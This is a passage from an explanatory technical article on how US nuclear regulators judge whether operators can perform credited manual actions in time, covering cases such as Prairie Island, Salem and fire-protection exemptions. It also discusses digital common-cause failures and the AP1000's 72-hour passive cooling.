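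In 2000 the committee still wanted to review the staff's evaluation of the standard before any endorsement. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a new rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant matters such as first-of-a-kind designs. The committee may therefore have less opportunity for such reviews in future, since a time standard for conventional plants might not qualify.

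### Nine things reviewers examine

In October 1997 the NRC warned, in *Information Notice No. 97-78*, that more owners of operating reactors were crediting operators in place of automatic equipment or changing the response times in their licensing basis, often without adequately considering human performance. The notice went to the owners of all operating reactors. An information notice imposes no requirements, but this one lists nine things that the staff typically examine in such a proposal.

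Suppose a motor-driven valve no longer closes automatically to isolate a leaking branch of a cooling-water system. The owner wants a field operator to close a hand valve instead. The table applies the nine items to this example.

| Item | Questions about the hand valve |
|---|---|
| Action | Which valve must the operator close? |
| Environment | Could the room be hot, flooded, dark or radioactive? |
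| Access route | Can the operator get in and out during the accident? |
| Procedure | Which written step sends the operator there? |
| Training | Have the operators practised the task, and do they need a special qualification? |
| Extra staff and equipment | Does the operator need a second person, a ladder or a key? |
| Information | Which instruments show the control room that the branch is leaking and that the valve has closed, and will they work in accident conditions? |
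| Recovery from error | If the operator closes the wrong valve, can the crew correct the mistake, and how long would that take? |
| Risk significance | How much would a failure of this action add to the plant's risk? |

Most of these items affect the time required. Suppose the time available is 25 minutes. The control room needs 5 minutes to recognise the leak and call the field operator, who needs 6 minutes to fetch a key and reach the room and 4 to turn the handwheel. The total is 15 minutes. If the operator closes the neighbouring valve by mistake, the crew needs 3 more minutes to notice that the flow has not changed, and the operator needs 5 to correct the error. The total is then 23 minutes, which is still within the time available.

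If a locked door added three minutes, an operator recovering from a mistake would finish a minute too late, while one who made no mistake would still have seven minutes to spare. An owner who timed only error-free runs would miss this problem. The staff also applied the standard's single-error rule.

The staff also consulted the times in the standard's 1984 edition, although their advisory committee had found no basis for those in the newer edition. The staff treated the 1984 times as estimates of reasonable response times. Plant owners could use times from other sources if the supporting analysis accounted for human performance.

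The NRC was stricter about using operators to cover for defective equipment. A plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, require certain equipment to be operable, meaning able to perform its safety function. Under the agency's Generic Letter 91-18, an owner could not count equipment as operable if manual action had replaced its automatic protection of a safety limit. In other cases, the staff expected that few manual substitutes would qualify and that they would be used only until the owner could promptly repair the automatic function.

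Under the NRC's current review plan, human factors specialists also review a modification if it could be significant for safety and affects what operators do, the order or timing of their tasks, or their overall workload. Even a small equipment change can meet these conditions.

### Prairie Island's hour

In June 1995 the owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota found reason to doubt that its emergency intake line could carry enough water when the river was low, since no one had shown that it could. The line was built to survive an earthquake and supply river water to the pumps that cool safety equipment. In a test that November, the flow fell short of the design value even at normal river levels, and an engineering analysis found that the line could not deliver the design flow at low levels.

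The owner's solution was to reduce the demand for water by having operators isolate nonessential cooling loads after an earthquake. The owner assumed they would have time to do this because the ordinary intake canal, which was not designed for earthquakes, would remain available for at least an hour, and the river would not fall to its low level during that hour.

The NRC reviewed this analysis in December 1995 and concluded that the owner should have sought approval first. The safety analysis report had never evaluated use of the canal after an earthquake. Operators could also omit a step or isolate the wrong load, which could cause failures that no one had analysed. The NRC took escalated enforcement action, including a civil penalty.

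The hour in this case came entirely from an assumption about the canal, so better training could not have made it more reliable. If an earthquake had blocked the canal immediately, the operators would have had to isolate the loads while the pumps were already short of water. A reviewer who looked only at how quickly operators could close the valves would have missed the assumption about the canal, which was the weakest part of the case.

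### Salem's 11.3 minutes

The second reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, had a problem with the changeover from tank water to collected water after a pipe break. According to the NRC, this changeover can be manual, automatic or a mixture of the two, and all three are somewhat vulnerable to human error and equipment failure. The NRC had approved Salem's mixed version to replace a fully manual one. Some valves moved automatically, but operators still had to take more than ten actions after the tank's low-level alarm.

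In March 1996 the owner changed the emergency procedures, essentially creating a new changeover. Operators had to respond faster, and in some cases the flow of water to the core would stop temporarily. For a small pipe break, the owner assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes in total. The NRC (1997) reported that the interruption would let the core heat up and that the owner had wrongly decided the change needed no prior approval.

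In spring 1997, NRC inspectors found too little evidence that operators could finish the changeover in time in the worst case, when the valve between the tank and one set of pumps fails to close automatically. The procedures included extra steps for this failure, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce it, and the crew tests the owner used to support the new times did not account for those steps. The owner's analysis also left out operator errors that could have slowed the changeover. The NRC cited two violations over the changeover and chose not to cite five others from the same inspection.

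Even if the valve had closed, 11.3 minutes would have been short by the standard's measure. The 1994 edition allows one minute for each manipulation. If the new procedure included eleven manual actions, each a single manipulation, they would take up 11 minutes and leave 18 seconds to notice the alarm and find the right page. A practised crew might work several switches in a minute, so the changeover would not necessarily have failed. But the owner's case depended heavily on timing crews in realistic conditions, including the failed valve.

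### When an owner needs approval first

American owners can make many changes to a plant without asking the NRC. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) sets the limits. In 1997 an owner needed prior approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC proposed a revision in October 1998 and issued the final version a year later, according to its *Regulatory Guide 1.187*. The table compares the 1997 test with the present wording in the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. A change that meets any one condition requires approval.

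| Effect of the change | 1997 test | Present test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an accident or malfunction already analysed | May increase | More than a minimal increase |
| Consequences of such an accident or malfunction | May increase | More than a minimal increase |
| New accidents | Possibility of a different type | Possibility of a different type |
| New malfunctions | Possibility of a different type | Possibility of a different result |
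| Safety margin | Reduces the margin defined in the basis for a technical specification | Exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| Method of analysis | No separate condition | Departs from the method in the safety analysis report |

An owner also needs approval for any change to the technical specifications themselves.

The current regulation defines the procedures in the safety analysis report to include "assumed operator actions and response times". An owner who cuts a credited time from 20 minutes to 15 has therefore changed a procedure, even if the equipment stays the same, and must check the change against these conditions.

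At the failure rates the staff assumed in 1982, replacing an automatic start with a manual start by a stressed operator makes failure a hundred times as likely, which could hardly be a minimal increase. Smaller changes can be harder to judge, such as cutting the time available from 20 minutes to 18 for a task that crews finish in six. The 1997 test was stricter in such cases because any possible increase required a review.

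A change that needs approval may still be acceptable, and adding manual steps does not always require approval. In the 1997 notice, the NRC described an owner whose modification to a post-accident sampling system added to the steps operators needed to start it. The staff decided that no prior approval was necessary because the system played no direct part in controlling an accident, the crew had other ways to take samples, and a mistake would not reduce the safety margin.

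The present rule has a weakness when an owner makes many small changes, because each new evaluation starts from a safety analysis report that is taken to include the earlier ones. An owner might therefore make five changes that each add 30 seconds to the same task, find each increase minimal, and lengthen the task by two and a half minutes without asking the NRC. The owner must record the reasons for each decision and send the agency a summary at least every two years. But the owner has to keep records of procedure changes for only five years, while a credited action can stay in the safety case for decades.

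The NRC may soon let owners use estimates of risk in these decisions. A guide that the NRC (2026) issued in June already accepts one risk-informed process for evaluating plant changes. The agency's proposed licensing rule would go further. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, owners could choose to use figures such as the estimated frequency of core damage, together with safety margins and the plant's layers of protection, to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The NRC says this would supplement, not replace, the existing licensing basis. Public comments are due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

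This could make a large difference for manual actions. Suppose a plant needs an action once in 100,000 years, and any failure damages the core. Replacing automatic controls that fail once in 10,000 demands with operators who fail once in 100 would add about one core-damage accident in ten million years. The owner could call that increase minimal, even though the action would be a hundred times more likely to fail. The result also depends on a human failure probability that may be badly wrong, as the widely differing estimates for the condenser leak showed.

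### Lists of time-critical actions

Plants now keep lists of time-critical actions and re-time them. These are the manual actions that operators must complete within a set time to keep the plant within its safety analysis. Owners share some of this work. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group (PWROG, 2024) lists in its project catalogue a 2021 project to update its guidance on these actions. Some plants also mark the actions in operators' procedures. For the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, Volian (2024), which makes software for writing procedures, added step types that print a clock and a triangle around the number of a time-critical step.

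A list of time limits is most useful if it gives the source of each limit as well as the number of minutes. In a hypothetical entry, operators have 12 minutes to close a valve before a tank runs dry, and the slowest crew has taken nine. The owner then adds a step in which a second operator confirms that it is the right valve. In a new timing test, the slowest crew takes 11 minutes, so the action still passes, but its margin has fallen from three minutes to one. The owner can now simplify the task before another small change uses up the last minute. Because the entry gives the source of the limit, it also shows which action to check if the tank turns out to hold less water than the analysis assumed.

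Owners can take these measurements during regular training. According to an NRC inspection procedure, plants typically divide their operators' 24-month refresher programme into several training cycles. An owner could therefore time every crew on the most important actions within two years. Local actions need a separate check at the equipment, because a control-room simulator cannot show how long it takes to walk to a valve and turn it.

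Timed exercises leave out some delays of an ordinary shift. In March 2025 the NRC issued a notice of violation to the owner of Arkansas Nuclear One because a licensed operator had repeatedly visited websites unrelated to work while on watch in the control room. The violation did not concern a time-critical action, but an operator looking at another screen may notice a slow change later than a crew expecting a test. An owner can allow for this by adding time for detection or installing an alarm that is hard to miss.

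## Manual actions after a fire or a failure of digital protection

A single fire can burn the cables of both a pump and its backup, and a single software fault can disable every channel of a digital protection system. Operators may then have to take manual actions that a fire barrier or an automatic actuation would have made unnecessary. The plant's owner must show that the operators would have enough time to take them.

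### Why operators replaced fire barriers

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame ignited a cable seal. *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), from an American group critical of nuclear power, reports that the fire burned for seven hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them for safety equipment. Cables for duplicate equipment ran so close together that the fire damaged both sets. The operators kept the cores cool with manual work, alternative switching and temporary wiring, but the NRC's review group recommended barriers, distance and sprinklers rather than more reliance on such improvisation.

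In 1980 the NRC put these into Appendix R of its reactor regulations. Section III.G.2 concerns redundant trains, which are duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the same safety job. If cables or equipment of two trains share a fire area outside the containment, the owner must keep one train free of fire damage in one of three ways:

- a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours
- a gap of more than 20 feet (6.1 metres) with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers
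- a barrier that can withstand fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression

The surviving train has to bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling circuit is still hot. Appendix R applies to plants licensed before 1979, and newer plants have similar conditions in their licences.

In the early 1990s the NRC learned that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants had wrapped around their cables, would not withstand a fire for its rated time. Instead of replacing it, some owners relied on procedures for operators to go out and work valves and circuit breakers by hand if a fire disabled the controls. A procedure is usually much cheaper than rewrapping or rerouting cables in a finished plant. When the NRC objected in 2002, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, replied that such local actions were widespread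 and had been common before the trouble with Thermo-Lag. According to NIRS, one plant, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, had more than 100 unapproved actions.

Section III.G.2 does not list manual actions, so an owner who relied on them in place of a barrier needed an exemption. The NRC reminded owners of this again in June 2006.

### Feasible and reliable

*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, October 2007) describes the NRC's method for judging these actions. NRC staff use it when they review requests for exemptions. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under the varying conditions of real fires. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

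The owner's analysis has four parts:

1. Calculate the time available, allowing for fires that grow at different speeds and for detectors that respond late.
2. Time a crew in a demonstration that covers detection, diagnosis, collecting procedures and tools, travel, the work itself and a check that it succeeded.
3. Compare the two times. If the demonstration fits, the action is feasible.
4. Allow for delays that the demonstration left out. If the total still fits, and the action meets the other criteria, it is reliable.

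The other criteria overlap with the list NRC reviewers already used for manual actions, including access, staffing and training. In a fire, though, burned cables can touch and send current to a valve motor that nobody has switched on. The motor may then drive the valve so hard that it jams, and an operator who reaches the handwheel in time can't turn it. The owner therefore has to show both that someone could get to the equipment and that it would still work.

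When the clock starts depends on the type of action. Operators take a preventive action as soon as they have located the fire, for example by cutting power to a valve before damaged cables can make it move. They take a reactive action only after something has gone wrong. For reactive actions, the analyst must assume that the equipment fails at the worst possible moment, which is not always the earliest. A diesel generator that loses its cooling water while running under load might fail within three minutes. If it loses the water before it starts, the operators can keep it off until they have restored cooling.

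The demonstration should be as realistic as the owner can reasonably make it. Operators who would probably need breathing apparatus should wear it, and those who would have to come from elsewhere should start as far away as is reasonable. The owner should not pick the most recently trained crew and let it rehearse. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the NRC generally does not credit the action.

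Even a good demonstration can't reproduce all the conditions of a real fire. With the reactor running, an operator may have to pretend to turn a valve. There are no hoses in the corridor or water on the floor, and nobody is afraid. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a radio may fail or a handwheel may be stiff. Crews also differ in strength, teamwork and how well they tolerate a face mask. The extra time in the fourth step has to cover all of this and the time needed to notice and correct a mistake.

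### Nine minutes, doubled

In one example in NUREG-1852, a fire could open the pressuriser's relief valves, the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. To prevent this, an operator goes to an electrical cabinet and pulls the fuses.

| Step | Time in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire and find the procedure | 5 minutes |
| Choose an operator and give instructions | 1 minute |
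| Travel to the cabinet | 1 minute |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 minute |
| Report to the control room | 1 minute |
| Total | 9 minutes |

The time available is 20 minutes, so the action is feasible with 11 minutes to spare. If the owner doubles the demonstrated time to allow for what the demonstration left out, the total is 18 minutes and the margin falls to two minutes.

The factor of two came from a panel of six experts in plant operation, inspection, fire risk and human factors. The NRC convened them in April and May 2004 after a search found no usable data. Each expert privately wrote down how many minutes to add to the nine, then wrote down a second figure after the panel had discussed their reasons. The first estimates ranged from 1 to 30 minutes, and the second from 9 to 18.

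| Expert | First estimate of extra time | Second estimate | Total with second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 6.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |

Doubling gives the lowest of the six totals. Two of the experts' totals exceeded the 20 minutes available, and the average of the six is 20.5 minutes. The action is therefore borderline by the panel's own figures, although it passes the test the panel went on to recommend. The discussion brought the estimates closer together, but this agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the six experts had just heard each other's reasons.

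A factor of two looks safer for longer tasks. In another example, operators had to restore a cooling-water system after a fire had closed three of its valves. The base time was 32 minutes, and the panel added between 11.2 and 27.5 minutes, or 35% to 86%. The panel settled on a factor of at least two for all local actions after a fire, provided that the demonstration and the calculation of time available were sound.

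A multiplier may add too little time to short tasks. A locked door might delay an operator by four minutes whether the job takes three minutes or forty, but doubling a three-minute job adds only three minutes. The NRC considered a fixed minimum, such as ten extra minutes, for this reason. In the fuse example, a ten-minute minimum would raise the total from 18 minutes to 19.

On the log-normal curve from the simulator studies, if the timed crew is average, doubling its time covers 95% of crews only when the spread σ is 0.42 or less. For the condenser leak at Oak Ridge, σ was about 0.89, and twice the median would have covered only 78% of crews. Doubling may cover more crews for fire actions, because walking to a cabinet and pulling fuses probably varies less than diagnosing a leak from several instruments. But timing one crew doesn't show whether that crew is average.

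NUREG-1852 does not require the factor of two. An owner can instead estimate each source of delay separately, or show that the calculation of the time available is conservative enough to cover the uncertainty. In the fuse example, an owner might argue that the 20 minutes are based on an unrealistically fast fire and that a realistic fire would allow 30. That argument can be legitimate if a calculation supports the 30 minutes.

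### The 2005 proposal

The panel's work was part of an attempt to make such actions generally acceptable. In March 2005, NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005) proposed a fourth option in section III.G.2, which would let owners rely on local actions without an exemption if the actions met set criteria and the fire area had detectors and automatic suppression. The NRC hoped to avoid reviewing many separate exemption requests. The accompanying draft guide, NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2004), offered the factor of two as one way to show there was enough time. An action that took 15 minutes in the demonstration would need 30 minutes available.

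Almost nobody liked the proposal. The industry's objections are in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule*. Plant owners said that automatic suppression would be costly without clearly improving safety, and that many of them would instead need exemptions from that requirement. One estimated 20 exemptions for each reactor. They also called the factor of two arbitrary and argued that it duplicated the caution already built into their calculations of the time available.

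The NRC replied that the factor was in the draft guide, not the rule, and that a single value might or might not be enough. It kept the principle of a margin because a demonstration cannot reproduce smoke and the other effects of a fire. The complaint about double counting is fair where an owner can show how conservative the calculation is. However, conservative assumptions about the fire do not necessarily allow for a slow crew, and an owner who has not calculated either allowance cannot know that one is large enough for both.

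Critics of the industry objected for the opposite reason. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) had already opposed draft criteria from November 2003. In 2005 NIRS opposed the rule, arguing that manual actions were not equivalent to barriers, that they weakened the plant's layers of protection, and that the rule would damage public confidence in the NRC's enforcement of fire safety. It also objected that the public would lose the chance to challenge individual exemptions, that the NRC was abandoning its own orders on Thermo-Lag, and that nobody had properly considered fires started by an attack.

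Laboratories test fire barriers in a furnace that follows a standard temperature curve, but there is no comparable test for a crew. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS) pointed out that the timeline for a manual action starts when someone detects the fire, while the damage starts when the fire does. At Browns Ferry, operators could lose control of important equipment within 15 minutes of ignition. A barrier protects the cables even before anyone detects the fire.

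NIRS's own evidence also shows that fire barriers, like people, can fall short of the times assumed for them. In tests reported in April 2005, one type of barrier with a one-hour rating failed after 15 minutes, and another with a three-hour rating failed after 54 minutes. Furnace tests revealed these shortfalls before a fire did, but a plant that has never tested its crews under conditions similar to a fire has no such warning. NUREG-1852 later addressed part of the objection about undetected fires by requiring analysts to allow for slow detectors when they calculate the time available.

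The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006 because, according to its *Fire Protection Program* (2006), the rule would not reduce the number of exemption requests. The agency had not concluded that manual actions were unsafe or accepted NIRS's case against them, though NIRS supported the withdrawal. Owners with unapproved actions had six months to begin corrections and generally no more than three years to finish them. They could restore the barriers or separation, provide an alternative means of shutdown, apply for an exemption or adopt a separate risk-based fire standard. The commissioners preferred the risk-based standard to more exemptions.

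The remaining approach, applying for exemptions, was slow. The NRC acknowledged to the Nuclear Energy Institute in 2006 that relying on exemptions could take considerable resources on both sides. The owner of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania applied for an exemption in March 2009, and the NRC granted it two years later, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2011).

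### One software fault in every channel

A protection system has several channels so that one broken sensor or circuit cannot disable it. This works well if the channels fail independently, but in a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several at once. Digital systems are especially vulnerable because their channels may all run the same software, so a fault triggered by unusual conditions can appear in every channel at the same time.

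Suppose a system needs two of its three channels to work, and each channel fails independently once in 1,000 demands. Two or more will fail on the same demand about three times in a million. If a shared software fault also disables all three channels once in 10,000 demands, the system fails more than 30 times as often. A fourth channel with the same software would make almost no difference.

Designers respond with diversity, which means doing the same job in a different way. The IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes a diverse actuation system as a backup whose design differs from that of the main protection system. For example, simple hard-wired circuits might start the emergency pumps if the computers do not. Operators can also provide the backup if they have enough time and their own equipment still works.

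The second condition can be hard to meet because the same software fault may also affect the screens from which operators would learn that the protection has failed. If a crew has 40 minutes to start a pump by hand but the alarm depends on the failed computers, the crew may not know to act in time. An owner who wants credit for the manual backup therefore has to show that the crew would have working alarms, displays and controls.

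### The dispute over thirty minutes

In interim guidance from 2007, NRC staff called for an automatic backup wherever the plant needed protective action within 30 minutes. This resembled the European 30-minute rule but applied to an accident combined with a common-cause failure. That combination is beyond the design basis, so the NRC lets owners analyse it with best-estimate assumptions.

The industry wanted to justify each action by analysis instead. In a white paper that drew 32 comments from NRC staff (NRC, 2008), it pointed out that the NRC had already approved quicker manual actions at existing plants. After a loss of coolant, for instance, some plants relied on operators to act within 15 minutes to stop the injection pumps from delivering too much flow. Some also relied on them to shut down the reactor by hand within 15 minutes if the automatic trip failed.

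These examples show that the NRC had not treated 30 minutes as a minimum for every manual action. They are weaker evidence about software failures, because in most of them the operators would have had normal displays. The staff also asked whether the times in the list ran from the start of the event or from the first indication, and whether they were the time operators had or the time they needed.

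The white paper adapted the American Nuclear Society's 1994 standard to estimate the time required. It argued that if at least two separate alarms prompted operators to enter the emergency procedures, they would hardly need to diagnose the event. Diagnosis could then be allotted one minute, the same as a single manipulation. The paper also counted a group of related controls as one manipulation if they were together on a screen or panel, so opening two valves and starting a pump from the same panel would take one minute in total.

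| | 1994 standard, category IV | Industry white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fixed time for the action | 5 minutes | None |
| Two valves and a pump | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 28 minutes | 2 minutes |

The second total would grow with each procedure step the operators had to complete first, but the gap is still very large. Nearly all of it comes from the assumption about diagnosis. The NRC staff called this assumption unrealistic, because an accident with a common-cause failure would set off a cascade of alarms. They also noted that a computer system might fail only partly. This could be worse than a complete failure, because operators would notice a blank screen but might believe a frozen one showing readings from ten minutes earlier.

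The white paper proposed analysing, validating and then monitoring human performance, with some of the validation done after the NRC had issued the licence. The NRC staff asked why that validation should wait, whether the simulations would run in real time and what would happen if crews failed. The last question matters because an automatic backup is much harder to add once the plant is built.

### Four stages of proof

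The NRC staff later adopted a method that adds an early validation to the industry's three steps. It is in Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, the agency's manual for its reviewers. The table applies the four steps to an invented accident in which the digital protection fails and operators have 22 minutes to start the emergency pumps by hand.

| Stage | What the owner does | Time required | Margin |
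|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Estimates the time for each step in the procedure | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Preliminary validation | Walks operators through the task and finds that they must cross to another panel | 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Integrated validation | Runs full crews on a simulator in real time, with the digital displays failed; the slowest takes 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |
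| Long-term monitoring | Checks a later change to the procedure, which adds 3 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |

An owner who stopped after the analysis would believe the crew had more than twice the time it needed. The preliminary validation costs little and comes early enough for the designer to move a switch or add an automatic backup. The integrated validation is the strongest test, because the crew has to recognise the failure while dealing with everything else. Monitoring serves the same purpose as the lists of time-critical actions at operating plants.

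Under the 2007 guidance, this accident would have needed an automatic backup, because 22 minutes is less than 30. Under Appendix 18-A, the owner can try to prove that the operators are quick enough. In its companion guidance on digital protection, Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC kept the 30-minute figure only as an example of a small margin between the time available and the time required that calls for a closer review. The invented action would therefore get a closer review even at the first stage, when its margin was still 12 minutes.

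The change makes the rule more reasonable for simple actions with a clear alarm, but the result also depends more on the owner's estimates. The NRC's approach to fires is similar. After a software failure, however, the crew usually works in the control room, and a simulator can reproduce most of what it would see. No demonstration can safely reproduce a burning switchgear room, so the allowance for untested conditions has to cover more in the case of fires.

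The IAEA found no international agreement on how much diversity is enough. Countries differ on whether the backup may use software and on how high a safety class it needs. The agency lists manual actions among the possible means of diverse actuation, and it accepts that a backup may cover only some of the protection system's functions, for the more frequent initiating events. These events are more likely to coincide with a software failure. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands, an event expected every ten years will coincide with a failure about once in 100,000 years, while an event expected once in 10,000 years will do so about once in 100 million years.

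## Passive plants that need no operator action for 72 hours

Owners who rely on manual actions after a fire or a software failure have to show how fast their crews can work. Westinghouse, an American reactor company, tried to avoid this need in two pressurised water reactors, the AP600 and the larger AP1000. Their passive safety systems should keep the fuel cooled for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operators, pumps, diesel generators or power from the grid. The comparable European period without operator action is thirty minutes.

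Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP600 in June 1992 and received the NRC's final design approval in September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Final Rule*). Nobody has built an AP600, but AP1000s now run in China and in Georgia, USA.

### Where the heat goes

Suppose an AP1000 trips and loses its feedwater and all its alternating-current power, but no pipe has broken. NRC's *Passive Core Cooling System*, a training manual, describes how the plant then gets rid of its decay heat:

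1. Valves open at the outlet of a heat exchanger, a bank of C-shaped tubes under water in a large tank inside the containment. Air pressure holds these valves shut, so they also open if the air supply fails.
2. Hot water from the reactor rises into the tubes, cools and sinks back. The exchanger is higher than the cooling circuit, so the difference in density is enough to drive the flow.
3. After about two hours the water in the tank boils. The steam spreads through the containment and condenses on its steel wall.
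4. The condensed water runs down into a gutter. Valves in the gutter's drain line have closed, so the gutter overflows and the water returns to the tank.
5. Water from a second tank, on the roof, runs down the outside of the steel wall and evaporates into a rising current of air.

The valves have to move only once. After that, the first tank keeps reusing its water, while the roof tank gradually empties.

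If a pipe has broken, the reactor also needs new water, which comes from four sources.

| Source | What drives the water | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Core makeup tanks | Gravity, as hot water or steam from the circuit takes the place of the cold water | From the start, at full reactor pressure |
| Accumulators | Compressed nitrogen | For several minutes, once the reactor's pressure drops below theirs |
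| Tank inside the containment | Gravity | Once the reactor has lost nearly all its pressure |
| Water on the containment floor | Gravity | After several hours or several days, depending on the break |

As the core makeup tanks drain, the AP1000 opens a series of valves to lower the reactor's pressure enough for water to flow in by gravity. The last of these are squib valves, which open with a small explosive charge and stay open. Other squib valves open the lines from the tank and the flooded containment floor.

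The batteries power the sensors, the logic and the displays operators use to follow the accident. They also fire the squib valves and drive the motors of the earlier pressure-release valves, but they don't run any pumps. Some of the AP1000's batteries are meant to last 24 hours and others 72.

The heat exchanger sits in boiling water and cannot cool the reactor below that water's temperature. It is meant to bring the reactor to 420°F (216°C) within 36 hours. NRC guidance had called for cold shutdown, about 93°C, in the same time using only safety-grade equipment. James Taylor, the agency's executive director for operations, recommended accepting the higher temperature. Taylor (1994) explained in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* that the guidance called for a cold reactor so that staff could inspect and repair it. Ordinary pumps could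 cool it the rest of the way later.

### Weak forces and stuck valves

Many of the lines contain check valves, which let water through in one direction and have no motor. A pump in an older plant can force a stuck check valve open, but a column of water a few metres high may not be able to. This was one of the NRC staff's main doubts about passive designs.

The staff had normally treated check valves as passive parts, like pipes, which analysts need not assume will fail during an accident. In his 1994 paper, Taylor cited an IAEA estimate that check valves fail 3 to 30 times per million hours, about as often as motor-driven valves. Truly passive parts fail about 3,000 times less often. Even at the lower rate, a check valve tested once a year has a 2.6% chance of failing before its next test.

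He recommended that designers of passive plants assume a check valve could be the single failure in an accident, unless they could show that its probability of failure was about one in 10,000 a year or less, roughly the rate for passive components. The NRC's commissioners agreed, though one of them, Gail de Planque, warned that the extra valves and pipes might make some systems less reliable. The AP1000's designers partly addressed the problem with check valves that are normally open in the lines from the core makeup tanks.

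### What operators may do on the first day

The AP1000 is designed to need no operator action for 72 hours, but operators may want to act sooner. If alternating-current power is missing for as long as 24 hours, the plant automatically releases the reactor's pressure and switches to the gravity supply while the batteries can still fire the squib valves. The fuel stays cool, but this opens the reactor's cooling circuit and lets reactor water into the containment, which would take a long time and a lot of money to clean up. Operators who can see that the heat exchanger is working well would rather prevent this.

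The NRC asked about this in 2014, when Duke Energy was planning two AP1000s in Levy County, Florida. According to the design documents, the heat exchanger could remove heat "for an indefinite time", but it had become clear that some of the condensed water would not return to the tank. The tops of the tubes are only a few feet below the water's surface, so the exchanger would lose cooling area long before the tank was empty.

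In *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, Waters (2014) proposed to the agency that the licensing basis replace the open-ended claim with one of at least 72 hours. Waters acknowledged that the supporting analysis assumed operators would act to keep the circuit closed past the time of the automatic release. The AP1000 can therefore keep its fuel cool for three days without operator action, but doing so with the heat exchanger alone requires an operator.

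The draft answers also estimated how often the exchanger would cool too slowly to reach 216°C in time. Multiplying the chances of losing the grid, losing both standby diesel generators, failing to recover the grid within a day and having unusually high decay heat gave about once in a million years of operation. By comparison, a small pipe break, which also leads to the release of pressure, was expected about once in 2,000 years. If the exchanger did cool too slowly, the reactor would still be stable, but hotter than 216°C.

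### Three days of heat

The decay-heat formula from the first section shows how much water 72 hours requires. Integrating it from shutdown to time τ gives the total heat:

E = P₀ × (0.0622 / 0.8) × [τ^0.8 + T^0.8 − (τ + T)^0.8]

For 72 hours, τ is 259,200 seconds. After an 18-month run, T is about 47 million seconds, and the bracket comes to about 15,370. Multiplying by 0.07775 gives 1,195 seconds, so the decay heat over three days equals the heat the reactor produces in 20 minutes at full power. For a 3,400-megawatt core, the size of the AP1000's, this is 4.1 terajoules. A kilogram of water at 20°C absorbs about 2.59 megajoules as it warms and boils away.

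| Time since shutdown | Seconds of full power | Heat (terajoules) | Water boiled away (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 535 | 1.8 | 700 |
| 72 hours | 1,195 | 4.1 | 1,570 |
| 7 days | 2,183 | 7.4 | 2,860 |

The AP1000's operating limits require at least 756,700 US gallons (about 2,860 cubic metres) of water in the roof tank. That is 1.8 times the volume the formula gives for 72 hours. The water would last a week if all of it evaporated.

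Some of the water runs off into drains instead of evaporating. It has to spread over a very large steel surface and never wets all of it. To keep the film from breaking up, the tank has to deliver more water than the wall can evaporate. The outlet pipes inside the tank stand at different heights, so the flow drops in steps as the water level falls past each one. The flow therefore roughly follows the decline in decay heat without a control valve.

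Analysts also have to account for heat that the formula leaves out. After a large pipe break, the reactor's water enters the containment at around 300°C, and the hot metal of the reactor adds stored heat. Analysts also use unfavourable values for decay heat and the weather. But moving air alone carries off part of the heat, and the concrete inside the containment absorbs some. The simple estimate is good enough to check that the tank's size is of the right order of magnitude, but not to determine how much margin the plant has.

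### Why 72 hours

The 72-hour figure came from requirements for new reactors that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote on behalf of American electricity companies, which would be the buyers. The requirements included that passive systems work for 72 hours without operators or outside help. Taylor passed the number on to the commissioners in 1994 without giving a reason. In the 2014 draft answers, the purpose of the 72 hours was to allow "ample time for decision-making and initiation of recovery actions". That justifies a long grace period, but 48 or 96 hours would serve the same purpose, so the figure is a convention like the thirty-minute rule, although a much more generous one.

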